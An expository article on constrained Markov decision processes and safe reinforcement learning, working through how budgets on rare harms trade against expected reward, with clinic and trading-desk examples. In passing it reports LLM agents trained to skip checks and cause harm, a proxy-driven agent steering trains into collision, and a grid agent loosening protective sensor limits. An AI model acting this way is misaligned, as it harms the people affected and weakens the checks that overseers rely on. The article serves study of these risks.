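# When safe policies earn less: expected reward under constraints on rare, high-cost events

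## Rewards, costs and constraints in sequential decisions

In sequential decision-making, each choice affects both what the decision-maker gains now and the situation they face next. Examples include a doctor adjusting a drug dose every few hours, a fund rebalancing its holdings each day, and a software agent working through a task one command at a time. Often the decision-maker wants to earn as much as possible on average while keeping some serious but infrequent harm, such as a fatal reaction or a ruinous loss, within a limit. These aims can conflict. A way of acting that avoids a rare disaster may earn less on average than one that risks it, because the precaution reduces the reward slightly every time and the disaster almost never happens.

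García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reproduce an example that Heger devised in 1994. Excluding a later reward that is the same for both policies, policy π earns 311 on average but can earn as little as 44, while policy μ always earns 310. Choosing the policy with the higher average therefore means accepting a possible shortfall of 266 for an average gain of 1.

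The pattern also appears in current AI systems. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that carry out ordinary requests with software tools. In a small share of episodes, a hidden hazard makes it harmful to act without checking first. Episodes in which the agent acted at once earned a higher mean reward than those in which it checked, even though they included every harmful episode. The researchers then trained the model Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common method for raising mean reward. On one benchmark, its completion rate on harmless requests rose from 65 to 86 per cent, and the share of hazardous episodes in which it did harm rose from 31 to 86 per cent. This result is partly by design, because the reward deducts a little for every check. The hazard on that benchmark is also not rare, since it occurs in one episode out of ten. With a rarer hazard, the mean reward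 would favour acting at once even more.

### States, actions and expected return

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. A *state* describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that knowing the earlier history would not improve predictions of what comes next. In each state the decision-maker chooses an *action*. The process then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the decision-maker receives a *reward*, which is a single number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "raise the dose if the fever persists, otherwise hold it". The choice may also be random. One run of the process from start to finish is an *episode*.

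Rewards arrive at different times, and the usual practice is to *discount* the later ones. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. The *expected return* of a policy π is the average total of discounted reward that it earns:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots\big]$$

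Here $r_0$ is the reward at the first step, $r_1$ the reward one step later and so on, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that could happen under the policy. In reinforcement learning, a program finds a policy with a high $J$ through trial and error. García and Fernández call maximising $J$ alone "risk-neutral" because it ignores how widely the returns vary around their mean.

### Costs, budgets and the constrained model

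The *cost* is a number that measures harm separately from the reward, so that harm can be limited. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 when the harmful event happens and 0 otherwise, but it can also measure an amount, such as the dose a patient has received so far. A *constraint* is a limit on some measure of cost, and the *budget* is the level of that limit.

A Markov decision process with costs and budgets is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave the model its standard treatment. His controller minimises one cost while it keeps other costs within fixed limits, and maximising a reward is the same problem with one sign reversed. In the notation now usual, the problem is

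$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m$$

where $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ is the expected total of the *i*-th cost under the policy and $d_i$ is its budget. Both sides of the problem are averages. The policy must have the highest average reward among all policies whose average cost fits the budget.

If the designer applies the same discount factor to cost as to reward, say γ = 0.99, a death at step 100 uses up only 37 per cent as much of the budget as a death at step 0. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives cost its own discount factor, and many experiments don't discount cost at all.

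Constraints can also make it necessary for the best policy to randomise. Without constraints, a problem with finitely many states and actions always has a best policy that makes no random choices. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit Altman with the general result that a constrained problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state but may choose its action by chance.

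A single constraint is enough to make a randomised policy the best choice, as a two-state example in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows. A decision-maker starts on the left three times in four and otherwise on the right, and only the first step counts. Moving from left to right earns a reward of 1 and −1 on a second score, which must average at least zero. Staying on the left earns nothing on either, and starting on the right earns 1 on both. Always moving brings the second score to −0.5, which breaks the constraint. Never moving satisfies it, with an average reward of 0.25. Moving with probability one third brings the second score to exactly zero and doubles the average reward to 0.5. However, according to the post, it can be hard to persuade people to accept randomised decisions, since those affected will ask why a particular case went the way it did.

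### Three actions and one harmful event

The following example combines these parts, using invented numbers. In each episode, the decision-maker takes one of three actions, and a harmful event may follow.

| Action | Reward per episode | Probability of the harmful event | In a clinic | On a trading desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 | 0.001 | Full dose of a strong drug | Large position on borrowed money |
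| Cautious | 8 | 0.0001 | Reduced dose with monitoring | Smaller, partly hedged position |
| Defer | 3 | 0 | Supportive care for now | Cash |

The cost is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost of an action is its event probability, and a budget is an upper limit on that probability. The rewards in the table exclude the harm of one event, which is denoted *H* and measured in the same units as the reward. The size of *H* is left unspecified because a great deal depends on it.

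In the clinical interpretation, an episode is one patient's course of treatment, the reward is the health benefit, and the event is a fatal reaction to the drug. A hospital with 2,000 such patients a year would average two of these deaths a year under the aggressive policy and one every five years under the cautious one. The zero for deferring covers only reactions to the drug. A patient may also die because treatment came late, and a fuller model would need a second cost for that.

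For the trading desk, an episode is one day, and the event is a loss so large that the fund has to close. At 250 trading days a year, this happens on average about once every four years under the aggressive policy and about once every forty under the cautious one. *H* is easier to state here than in the clinic because profits and losses are both measured in money, while there is no agreed way to weigh deaths against ordinary improvements in health. *H* is still more than the day's loss, because a closed fund also forgoes its later profits.

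### What "safe" means

Researchers call a policy *safe* when it satisfies the stated constraint, even if it can still cause harm. In the example, the aggressive policy is safe under a budget of 0.001. A budget of 0.0005 rules out always acting aggressively but allows the cautious policy, which still produces about 100 harmful events in a million episodes. Deferring is the sole safe choice only when the budget is zero.

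*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet a CMDP's cumulative budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions, because quiet episodes offset bad ones.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) describe the cost budget as a threshold that a human selects, and they discuss an objection that follows from this. If the designer writes the cost function badly, the agent can satisfy the constraint and still do harm, so constraints may only move the problem of stating what we want from the reward function to the cost function. They answer that prohibitions carry over between tasks more easily than goals do. For example, "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever job a robot has. This seems plausible, but they offer it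 as a conjecture, and it doesn't address harms that the designer never thought to include in the cost function.

### Two separate records

Reward and cost are recorded separately, so a harm that raises the cost may not affect the reward at all. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward for reaching a goal or pressing a button and incurs cost for entering a hazardous area or hitting a fragile object. They trained some agents on the reward alone, which contained no information about the hazards. Across 18 tasks, these agents earned high returns by taking unsafe actions. Agents trained with the same algorithm (PPO) plus a constraint had unsafe contacts at about a quarter of the rate and earned about a quarter of the return.

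That last figure overstates how much reward an agent must give up to be safe. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, the constrained agents earned almost nothing because they never learned to walk safely, and a better learner might have both stayed safe and earned reward. The unsafe contacts were also frequent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent will ignore a harm that its reward omits, but much weaker evidence of how much reward it must give up to avoid a rare harm.

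One could instead merge the two records and subtract *H* from the reward whenever the event happens. This fits the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that a single reward function can express any goal. Ray and colleagues object that the designer then has to decide how to weigh harm against task performance before seeing the resulting behaviour. The agent learns to do harm if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. A hospital board may find it easier to agree on "no more than one death in 2,000 patients" than on a value for *H*.

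### How an average can hide a rare event

An average weights each outcome by how often it happens. Suppose *H* is 1,000, a hundred times what an aggressive episode earns. One event in a thousand episodes then lowers the aggressive policy's average from 10 to 9, while the cautious policy's average falls from 8 to 7.9. The aggressive policy still leads, and someone who saw only the two averages could not tell that it causes ten times as many disasters as the cautious one. A policy that earned 9 in every episode, with no disasters, would have the same average as the aggressive one.

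The decision-maker has to estimate the probabilities from trial data. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, note that when a probability is tiny, a plain count of events in a simulation will more likely than not be zero. The aggressive policy has a 61 per cent chance of getting through 500 trial episodes without an event. If it does, the trial average is the same whether *H* is a thousand or a billion, because *H* never enters the sum. Over 1,000 trading days, however, the chance of at least one event is 63 per cent.

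Average reward is still sometimes the right basis for choosing a policy. If the reward includes *H* at its true size, and the people who bear the outcome care only about the long-run total, then the aggressive policy is the better choice at *H* = 1,000, and a constraint that forbids it wastes reward. An argument for a constraint has to show that one of those conditions fails. The reward may leave out the harm, or nobody may be able to put a number on it. The people affected may also be averse to risk, as Dong and colleagues assume of the users of AI agents. Risk-averse people would give up some average reward to avoid the gamble, so the mean overstates what a risky policy is worth to them. How much they would give up depends on their degree of aversion, which the researchers set themselves in *TAP*.

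Lam and Meesena observe that a conservative enough decision will avoid almost any catastrophe but is usually impractical. In the example, that decision is to defer every time, which earns a reward of 3.

### The order of work

Some constraints exclude only policies that nobody would have picked, so whoever sets a constraint should find out early whether it lowers the best achievable expected return. The size of that drop is the *reward loss*. The *shadow price* is how much the best achievable expected return rises per unit of additional budget.

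Constraints differ in what they limit, and Wachi and colleagues review seven common forms. The most familiar form, used in Altman's model, limits average cost. A constraint can also cap the probability of the event or apply to the worst few per cent of outcomes, using measures such as value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR). An almost-sure constraint forbids the event.

Designers can enforce a limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward, using a multiplier to adjust that penalty during training, or installing a safety filter that replaces an unsafe action before the agent carries it out. If nobody knows the hazards in advance, the agent has to learn about them while the limit applies, which restricts what it can try.

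At an event probability of 0.0001, the trading desk would wait an average of forty years for a single event, so it can hardly tell from its own record whether it kept to its budget.

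## Testing whether a constraint lowers expected reward, and by how much

A constraint removes policies from consideration. Whether this lowers the best achievable return depends on which policies it removes.

### The best safe policy can at most tie

Let Π be the set of all available policies, and let Π_safe contain those that satisfy the constraint. Then

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi_{\text{safe}}} J(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi} J(\pi)$$

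The best safe policy also belongs to Π, so the best policy in Π must earn at least as much. The two earn the same exactly when some policy with the highest return in Π also satisfies the constraint. Otherwise, every safe policy earns less than that maximum. The constraint is then *binding*, and the reward loss is the difference between the highest return in Π and the highest return among safe policies.

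The argument holds for any constraint, including a limit on CVaR or an outright ban, as long as the constrained and unconstrained problems share the same reward function, environment and available policies. A hospital that introduces a stricter dosing rule together with better monitors has changed the available policies too. Its patients may do better than before, but the rule alone could not have raised the best achievable result.

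To test whether a budget binds, one can find the best policy without the constraint and check whether it exceeds the budget. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) does this for an algorithm that chooses among controllers under a limit on average overshoot. The best policy without the limit overshot by about 2.0 cm on average, so any budget below that was binding. The lowest average any policy could achieve was 0.44 cm, by always choosing the controller with the smallest expected overshoot. The main experiment used a budget of 1.75 cm.

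This test can give the wrong answer when policies tie for the highest return. Suppose the cautious action in the three-action example also earned 10. A program that maximises reward might select the aggressive policy, which exceeds a budget of 0.0001, even though the cautious policy would satisfy it without losing any reward. The test should therefore compare the budget with the lowest cost among the policies that share the highest return.

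The inequality compares the best policies, and trained agents usually fall short of them. Suppose an agent trained without a constraint carries out the aggressive treatment so clumsily that it earns only 7. The cautious policy, at 8, beats it. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because a well-executed aggressive policy would still earn 10. In general,

$$J(\text{unsafe agent})-J(\text{safe agent})=\text{reward loss}+\text{safe agent's shortfall}-\text{unsafe agent's shortfall}$$

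where each shortfall is the distance from the best policy of that kind. Here the sum is 2 + 0 − 3 = −1. In Ray and colleagues' robot experiments, the safe agents had the larger shortfall, so the measured gap exaggerated the reward loss. In small problems one can avoid the difficulty altogether. With finitely many states and actions, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains, a CMDP is equivalent to a linear program, which a standard solver can solve exactly.

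### Reward loss at each budget

The table gives the reward loss at five budgets in the three-action example, leaving *H* out of the returns.

| Budget | Best policy | Best return | Reward loss | Best return without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Always aggressive | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.0002 | Aggressive one time in nine, otherwise cautious | 8.22 | 1.78 | 8 |
| 0.0001 | Always cautious | 8 | 2 | 8 |
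| 0.00005 | Cautious half the time, otherwise defer | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 0 | Always defer | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Switching from an always-aggressive policy to an always-cautious one prevents 90 per cent of the events and reduces reward by 2 units. Preventing the remaining 10 per cent reduces it by another 5.

This pattern is general when policies may randomise and the constraint limits an average. Write *R*(*d*) for the best return at budget *d*, and take any two budgets $d_1$ and $d_2$ with their best policies. At the start of each episode, toss a coin that selects the first policy with probability μ and the second otherwise. The expected cost of this mixture is at most $\mu d_1+(1-\mu)d_2$, and its return is the same weighted average of the two returns. The best policy at the intermediate budget must do at least as well:

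$$R(\mu d_1+(1-\mu)d_2)\;\ge\;\mu R(d_1)+(1-\mu)R(d_2)$$

A function with this property is *concave*. Its graph never bends upward, so each further cut in the budget reduces reward by at least as much per unit as the previous cut. The best policy first gives up the risks that earn the least reward relative to their danger.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves the same property for problems with continuous states and actions. It describes each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time the policy spends on each combination of state and action. Return and cost are both averages weighted by those shares. The average of two occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy that looks only at the current state, so the decision-maker doesn't have to remember the result of a coin toss.

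Concavity gives a lower limit on the loss at untested budgets, but the true loss can be far larger. Someone who had measured only the returns of 10 and 8, at budgets of 0.001 and 0.0001, could extend the straight line to a budget of zero and get a return of 7.78. Concavity guarantees that the true return is no higher than this, and in this case it is 3.

If the decision-maker may not randomise, the curve changes in steps. Tightening the budget from 0.0001 to 0.00005 then drops the return from 8 to 3, and tightening it further changes nothing. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that a ban on randomising can lose as much as the difference in return between the best and worst policies. The ban matters less in some continuous problems. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the best return is concave even for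 policies that make no random choices. Intuitively, when situations vary continuously, a fixed rule can treat slightly different cases differently, much as randomising would.

### The price of preventing one event

The slope of the curve is the shadow price. Because one unit of probability corresponds to one expected event, the slope equals the reward given up for each event prevented. It is about 2,222 (2 ÷ 0.0009) between budgets of 0.0001 and 0.001, and 50,000 (5 ÷ 0.0001) between 0 and 0.0001.

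For the clinic with 2,000 patients a year, switching from the aggressive to the cautious treatment gives up 4,000 units of health benefit a year and prevents 1.8 deaths. Switching from the cautious treatment to deferring, which reduces the risk to zero, gives up another 10,000 units a year and prevents 0.2 deaths. The second switch therefore gives up more than twenty times as much reward per death prevented.

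At a budget of exactly 0.0001 the curve has a corner, where loosening the budget raises expected reward by 2,222 per unit and tightening it lowers expected reward by 50,000 per unit. An optimiser usually reports a *Lagrange multiplier* for the constraint alongside the solution, and at the corner any number from 2,222 to 50,000 is a valid multiplier. *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints* (2026) states that, in its piecewise linear problem of sharing risk among participants with limited capacity, the smallest valid multiplier measures the gain from loosening a limit and the largest measures the loss from tightening it. According to *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019), the shadow price of a limit is zero if the solution does not reach that limit.

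The shadow price is also the value that a budget implies for the harm. Suppose the decision-maker subtracted *H* for each event instead of setting a budget. An action with reward *r* and event probability *p* would then be worth *r* − *pH*. The aggressive action would beat the cautious one as long as

$$10-0.001H>8-0.0001H,\quad\text{that is,}\quad H<2{,}222$$

and the cautious action would beat deferring as long as *H* was below 50,000. These are the two shadow prices again. A hospital board that sets a budget of 0.0001 is acting as if one death outweighs somewhere between 2,222 and 50,000 units of ordinary benefit. If it insists on zero, it is acting as if a death outweighs at least 50,000. A budget of 0.0005 implies exactly 2,222, because at any other price the board would do better to move to one end of that stretch of the curve.

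Few people who set such limits seem to do this calculation. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) describes safety regulation as placing an implicit value on public safety. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) finds that few regulators appear to have used systematic cost-benefit analysis to set an acceptable level of risk. Regulators can instead infer the level from people's behaviour or copy another industry. Maritime regulators, for example, took their target ratio of benefit to fatality risk from aviation and used company revenues to estimate the benefit. Working out the implied *H* at least gives a board a number it can recognise as too high or too low.

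The implied value holds only close to the budget, however, because a constraint doesn't act like a fixed penalty on each event. With a budget of 0.0005, always acting cautiously ranks above always acting aggressively, because only the cautious policy stays within the budget. Suppose a drug shortage then forces the clinic to defer in half of all cases. Treating the other half aggressively now brings the overall event probability to 0.0005, which is within the budget, and earns 6.5, compared with 5.5 for treating them cautiously. The shortage has reversed the ranking, even though the choice for each treated patient is the same as before.

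*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses an example of this kind to show that a constrained objective can violate *independence*. This axiom of expected-utility theory requires that mixing two options with the same third option leaves their order unchanged. A fixed *H* could never reverse the order in this way. In effect, the constraint assigns an event no penalty until the budget runs out and an infinite penalty afterwards. Anyone relying on an implied value should recalculate it when the available treatments or the mix of cases change.

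### Whether the reward counts the harm

Whether the safe policy earns less depends on how the reward accounts for *H*. The table gives the average reward per episode when the reward omits the harm and when it counts the harm at two sizes.

| Action | Harm omitted | *H* = 1,000 | *H* = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Cautious | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Defer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Loss from a budget of 0.0001 | 2 | 1.1 | 0 |

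If the reward omits *H*, the cautious policy's recorded reward will be 2 lower per episode, however harmful the event is. The true difference, including the harm, is 2 − 0.0009*H*. With *H* at 5,000, the aggressive policy is worse by 2.5 per episode, even though its recorded reward is 2 higher. A loss measured on a reward that omits the harm is therefore no evidence that the constraint was a mistake, only the amount to weigh against the harm prevented.

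With *H* counted at 1,000, below the shadow price of 2,222, the budget lowers the best expected reward by 1.1. With *H* counted at 5,000, the safe policy earns more than the unsafe one, and the policy with the highest expected reward already satisfies the budget, so no reward is lost. The budget may still protect against a badly trained agent or a mistaken estimate of *H*. A budget of zero would bind even with *H* at 5,000, which is well below the shadow price of 50,000 at the last step, and would lower the expected reward by 4.5. In general, a budget binds when the harm counted for one event is smaller than the gain from loosening the budget at that point, calculated from the reward without the harm.

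An agent can also ignore some of the harm that its designer included in the reward. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that must stop when a resource reaches zero. In one example, the agent is an AI assistant and the resource is a user's accumulated satisfaction. A moderately detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and subtracts 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and subtracts 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. If satisfaction is at 10 and one round remains, neither answer can subtract more than 10. The agent therefore calculates averages of 8 for the moderately detailed answer and 9 for the very detailed one, and picks the very detailed answer.

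Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this limited liability. A loss larger than 100 would not change the agent's choice, because the calculation caps losses at 10. A trading desk is in the same position if its own losses stop when the fund closes and the creditors bear the rest.

### When the event ends all later reward

A closed fund earns nothing afterwards, and this alone can make the cautious policy the better one. Suppose the desk faces the same choice every day until the event happens. Let *g* be the discount factor from one day to the next, *r* the day's reward and *p* the event probability. The desk collects *r* today and survives with probability 1 − *p* to face the same prospects tomorrow, so the value *V* of always taking one action satisfies

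$$V=r+g(1-p)V,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V=\frac{r}{1-g(1-p)}$$

| Discount factor *g* | Aggressive | Cautious | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 910 | 792 | 300 |
| 0.999 | 5,003 | 7,273 | 3,000 |
| 0.99999 | 9,901 | 72,728 | 300,000 |

The aggressive policy has a higher expected reward than the cautious one at *g* = 0.99 but a lower one at *g* = 0.999, and the two are equal near *g* = 0.9965. Above about *g* = 0.99994, deferring has a higher expected reward than the cautious policy.

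These crossings follow from the shadow prices. Rearranging the first equation gives *V* = *r* − *p*(*gV*) + *gV*, so an event removes *gV*, the discounted value of continuing, and this loss takes the place of *H*. *gV* is 2,222 at the first crossing and 50,000 at the second.

At a daily discount factor of 0.9965, a profit a year (250 trading days) from now counts for about 42 per cent of the same profit today. Only a desk that discounted more heavily than that would prefer the aggressive position. The second crossing corresponds to an annual discount of about 1.5 per cent. With these numbers, a desk that discounts by 5 or 10 per cent a year should choose the cautious position even if its objective does not include the harm of closing. A trader whose pay depends only on this month's result has a much shorter horizon and may choose differently.

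Jarne Ornia and colleagues find the same effect of the horizon in their model. When resources are low, the best policy takes more risk if few steps remain and favors survival if many do. In one example they computed, the best policy no longer uses the risky action once the horizon passes a threshold between 100 and 200 steps.

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the value of a fixed policy is a ratio of polynomials in the discount factor. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* that the values of two policies can cross only finitely many times as the discount factor rises, and that the set of best policies stops changing above some threshold. The discount factors therefore divide into finitely many ranges, each with its own best policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic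 control* (2026) describes. The example has three ranges.

Choosing a discount factor above the last threshold isn't always practical. Allamigeon and colleagues cite problems with *n* states in which 1/(1 − *g*) at the threshold is on the order of $2^{n/3}$, which is about a million for 60 states. A designer who trains an agent at *g* = 0.99 is therefore also making a decision about safety, possibly without realizing it.

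The calculation suits the trading desk better than the clinic, because a hospital goes on treating other patients after one has died. For the clinic, the death has to be included as *H* in the reward or as a cost in the constraint. Giving the future more weight also favours safety only while the rewards from continuing are positive. If later rewards are negative, failure avoids them by ending the process, and *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out that giving the future more weight can then encourage failure.

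### When the reward is only a proxy

The reward may also mismeasure what people want in ways unrelated to *H*. It is then a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for the real aim. By the subset argument, a constraint still can't raise the highest achievable proxy reward. However, the policy that maximizes proxy reward under the constraint can have a higher true value than the policy that maximizes it without the constraint.

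*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a railway example. An agent sets two switches at a junction, with four possible results. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a collision, at 0. The agent values the first three the same way but values the collision at 1, so it steers the trains into each other. A rule against collisions lowers the agent's best available score from 1 to 0.9 and raises the value to people from 0 to 0.9.

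Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state of a finite world as perfect, a mistake about a single state is enough for such a disastrous proxy to exist. A test of the agent's values could therefore miss such a proxy, but the proof doesn't establish how often training would produce one.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study what happens when a very capable agent maximises a fixed proxy. In their model, the designer attaches a true reward to each outcome, but the agent receives only the proxy. The agent learns about its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Their baseline is the best policy that can be chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. A typical example is an untrained neural network, which achieves nothing useful but does no great harm. A result counts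 as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between this baseline and the much lower value of maximising a reward unrelated to what the designer wants.

Their main theorem concerns how much information the proxy $\hat r$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$ if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\max}}\,D\big(V^\dagger\,\|\,\varepsilon\big)$$

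The left side is the information in bits. On the right, $p_{\max}$ is a capable agent's best chance of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The number ε is the average true reward from maximising an unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and ε, which grows as ε shrinks. The required information is therefore large when good outcomes are rare and the agent can seldom be sure of reaching a given one.

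The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The set of outcomes the agent can attain must be independent of what the designer values. The true rewards of different outcomes must also be independent draws from one distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good gives no information about a similar one. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a reward, but the groups must still be independent of each other.

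The size of the bound also depends heavily on its inputs. With $V^\dagger$ = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and $p_{\max}$ at one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger figures for a real coding agent. In a rough illustration, without measurements, they suppose that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

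Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capability can raise the true value, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. In this version the agent weighs the proxy reward against staying close to the harmless baseline, and a parameter λ sets how hard it pursues the proxy. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some positive λ with which the agent does better than the baseline. The proof requires finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the baseline policies, which look equally good in advance, actually differ in value. The result doesn't determine which λ to use or whether a particular proxy will work.

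This result is useful for constraints on rare events because it shows that a restriction can lower the recorded reward and still improve what people get. The rest of the result applies poorly to them. The theorem limits how far the agent may move from a baseline, whereas a budget limits how often a named event may happen. In the model, uninformed behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from an agent competent enough to reach extreme outcomes. In the clinic, uninformed behaviour is not safe, because picking one of the three treatments at random gives an event probability of about 0.00037, more than three times that of the cautious treatment.

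Marklund and colleagues also describe an agent that manages an electricity grid and has to reduce outages. It loosens the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which risks a much larger blackout. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues point out that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

### Conditions for a loss

A constraint lowers the expected reward that people could really have had if all of these conditions hold:

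1. The reward function, the environment and the available policies are the same with and without the constraint.
2. Every policy with the highest expected return breaks the budget. If even one satisfies it, the loss is zero.
3. The full harm of one event, including any later reward that it cuts off, is smaller than the gain per unit from loosening the budget. In the three-action example that gain is 2,222 at a budget of 0.0001 and 50,000 at a budget of zero.
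4. Apart from that harm, the reward measures what people want. If it is a poor proxy, a fall in recorded reward may be an improvement.

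## Choosing what the constraint limits: average cost, probability, tail or any occurrence

The total cost of an episode, written *C*, varies by chance even when the policy is fixed. A constraint therefore has to limit some feature of the distribution of *C*, such as its mean or its worst values. Two constraints that seem equally strict can allow different policies and lower the return by very different amounts.

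To compare them in the three-action example, let *H* be 5,000 and count each event as a cost of 5,000 instead of 1, so that cost and reward are in the same units. The reward still excludes the harm, so the returns stay at 10, 8 and 3.

### Average cost

The usual constraint in a CMDP limits the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le d$$

The expected cost is 5 for the aggressive policy, 0.5 for the cautious one and 0 for deferring. A budget of *d* = 0.5 is the same limit as the earlier budget of 0.0001, expressed in the new units, so the best return is again 8.

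Under a limit on mean cost, low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. A policy can even violate safety in every episode and still meet a limit on the mean if the violations are small enough, as Chen and Paternain (2024) point out in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

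In the three-action example, a limit on mean cost does account for the rare, high-impact event. The event's full cost counts toward the mean, and the aggressive policy's expected cost is ten times the cautious one's. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that limits on the mean overlook such events. This objection has more force when the same limit also covers frequent minor costs, because a policy can then reduce those and take a greater risk of disaster without exceeding the limit.

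### Probability of harm

A *probability constraint*, also known as a chance constraint, limits how often the cost exceeds a level ℓ:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C>\ell)\le\varepsilon$$

In the example, the only possible costs are 0 and 5,000, so this constraint limits the probability of the event whenever 0 ≤ ℓ < 5,000. With ε = 0.0001, the best return is 8, the same as with an expected-cost budget of 0.5.

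Limiting the probability of a cost above ℓ differs from limiting the expected cost when harms vary in size, because the probability doesn't depend on how far the cost exceeds ℓ. Suppose a trading desk could take a position that fails half as often as its cautious one but loses ten times as much when it fails. The probability of failure falls from 0.0001 to 0.00005, while the expected cost rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The new position is therefore better under a limit on probability but worse under a limit on expected cost.

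When an episode has many steps, the designer can count either unsafe episodes or unsafe steps. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) compares the two. It defines a policy as (1 − δ)-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy stays within a set of safe states for the whole episode. The cumulative alternative limits the expected number of unsafe steps per episode to δ.

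The chance of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. Every policy that meets the cumulative limit is therefore (1 − δ)-safe, but some (1 − δ)-safe policies exceed that limit. For example, a robot that enters a hazard in 5 per cent of its episodes and stays there for ten steps each time is 95 per cent safe, but it averages half an unsafe step per episode, ten times the cumulative limit at δ = 0.05.

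The probability constraint accepts more policies, so its best return is at least as high. Chen and colleagues also prove how much higher it can be. For episodes with steps numbered 0 to *T*,

$$\hat P^\star\;\le\;P^\star\;\le\;\hat P^\star+\hat\lambda^\star\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}$$

Here $P^\star$ is the best return under the probability constraint, $\hat P^\star$ is the best return under the cumulative constraint, and $\hat\lambda^\star$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the cumulative constraint when it is written as a limit on the share of time spent in safe states. In the three-action example, the event can happen only once per episode, which corresponds to *T* = 0, so the gap disappears. The proof assumes the policy class is rich enough to represent any policy. The multiplier depends on δ and may grow as the constraint becomes harder to satisfy, so a smaller δ does not always make the bound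 tighter.

Chen and colleagues first tested the constraints on an agent steering past obstacles. At equal levels of safety, the probability constraint gave higher returns than the cumulative constraint. They then trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit, aiming for 95 per cent of landings to be safe. Without a constraint, 84.3 per cent were safe. The cumulative constraint raised this to 89.0 per cent. The better of two methods for the probability constraint reached 95.3 per cent, with a return close to that of the unconstrained agents.

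The table gives their results on two Safety Gym tasks, with the standard deviation after each average return.

| Training | First task: return | First task: safe episodes | Second task: return | Second task: safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.8 ± 5.2 | 81% | 17.7 ± 2.9 | 80% |
| Cumulative constraint | 5.6 ± 5.9 | 89% | 7.9 ± 7.4 | 89% |
| Probability constraint | 6.8 ± 6.1 | 94% | 14.6 ± 2.3 | 99% |

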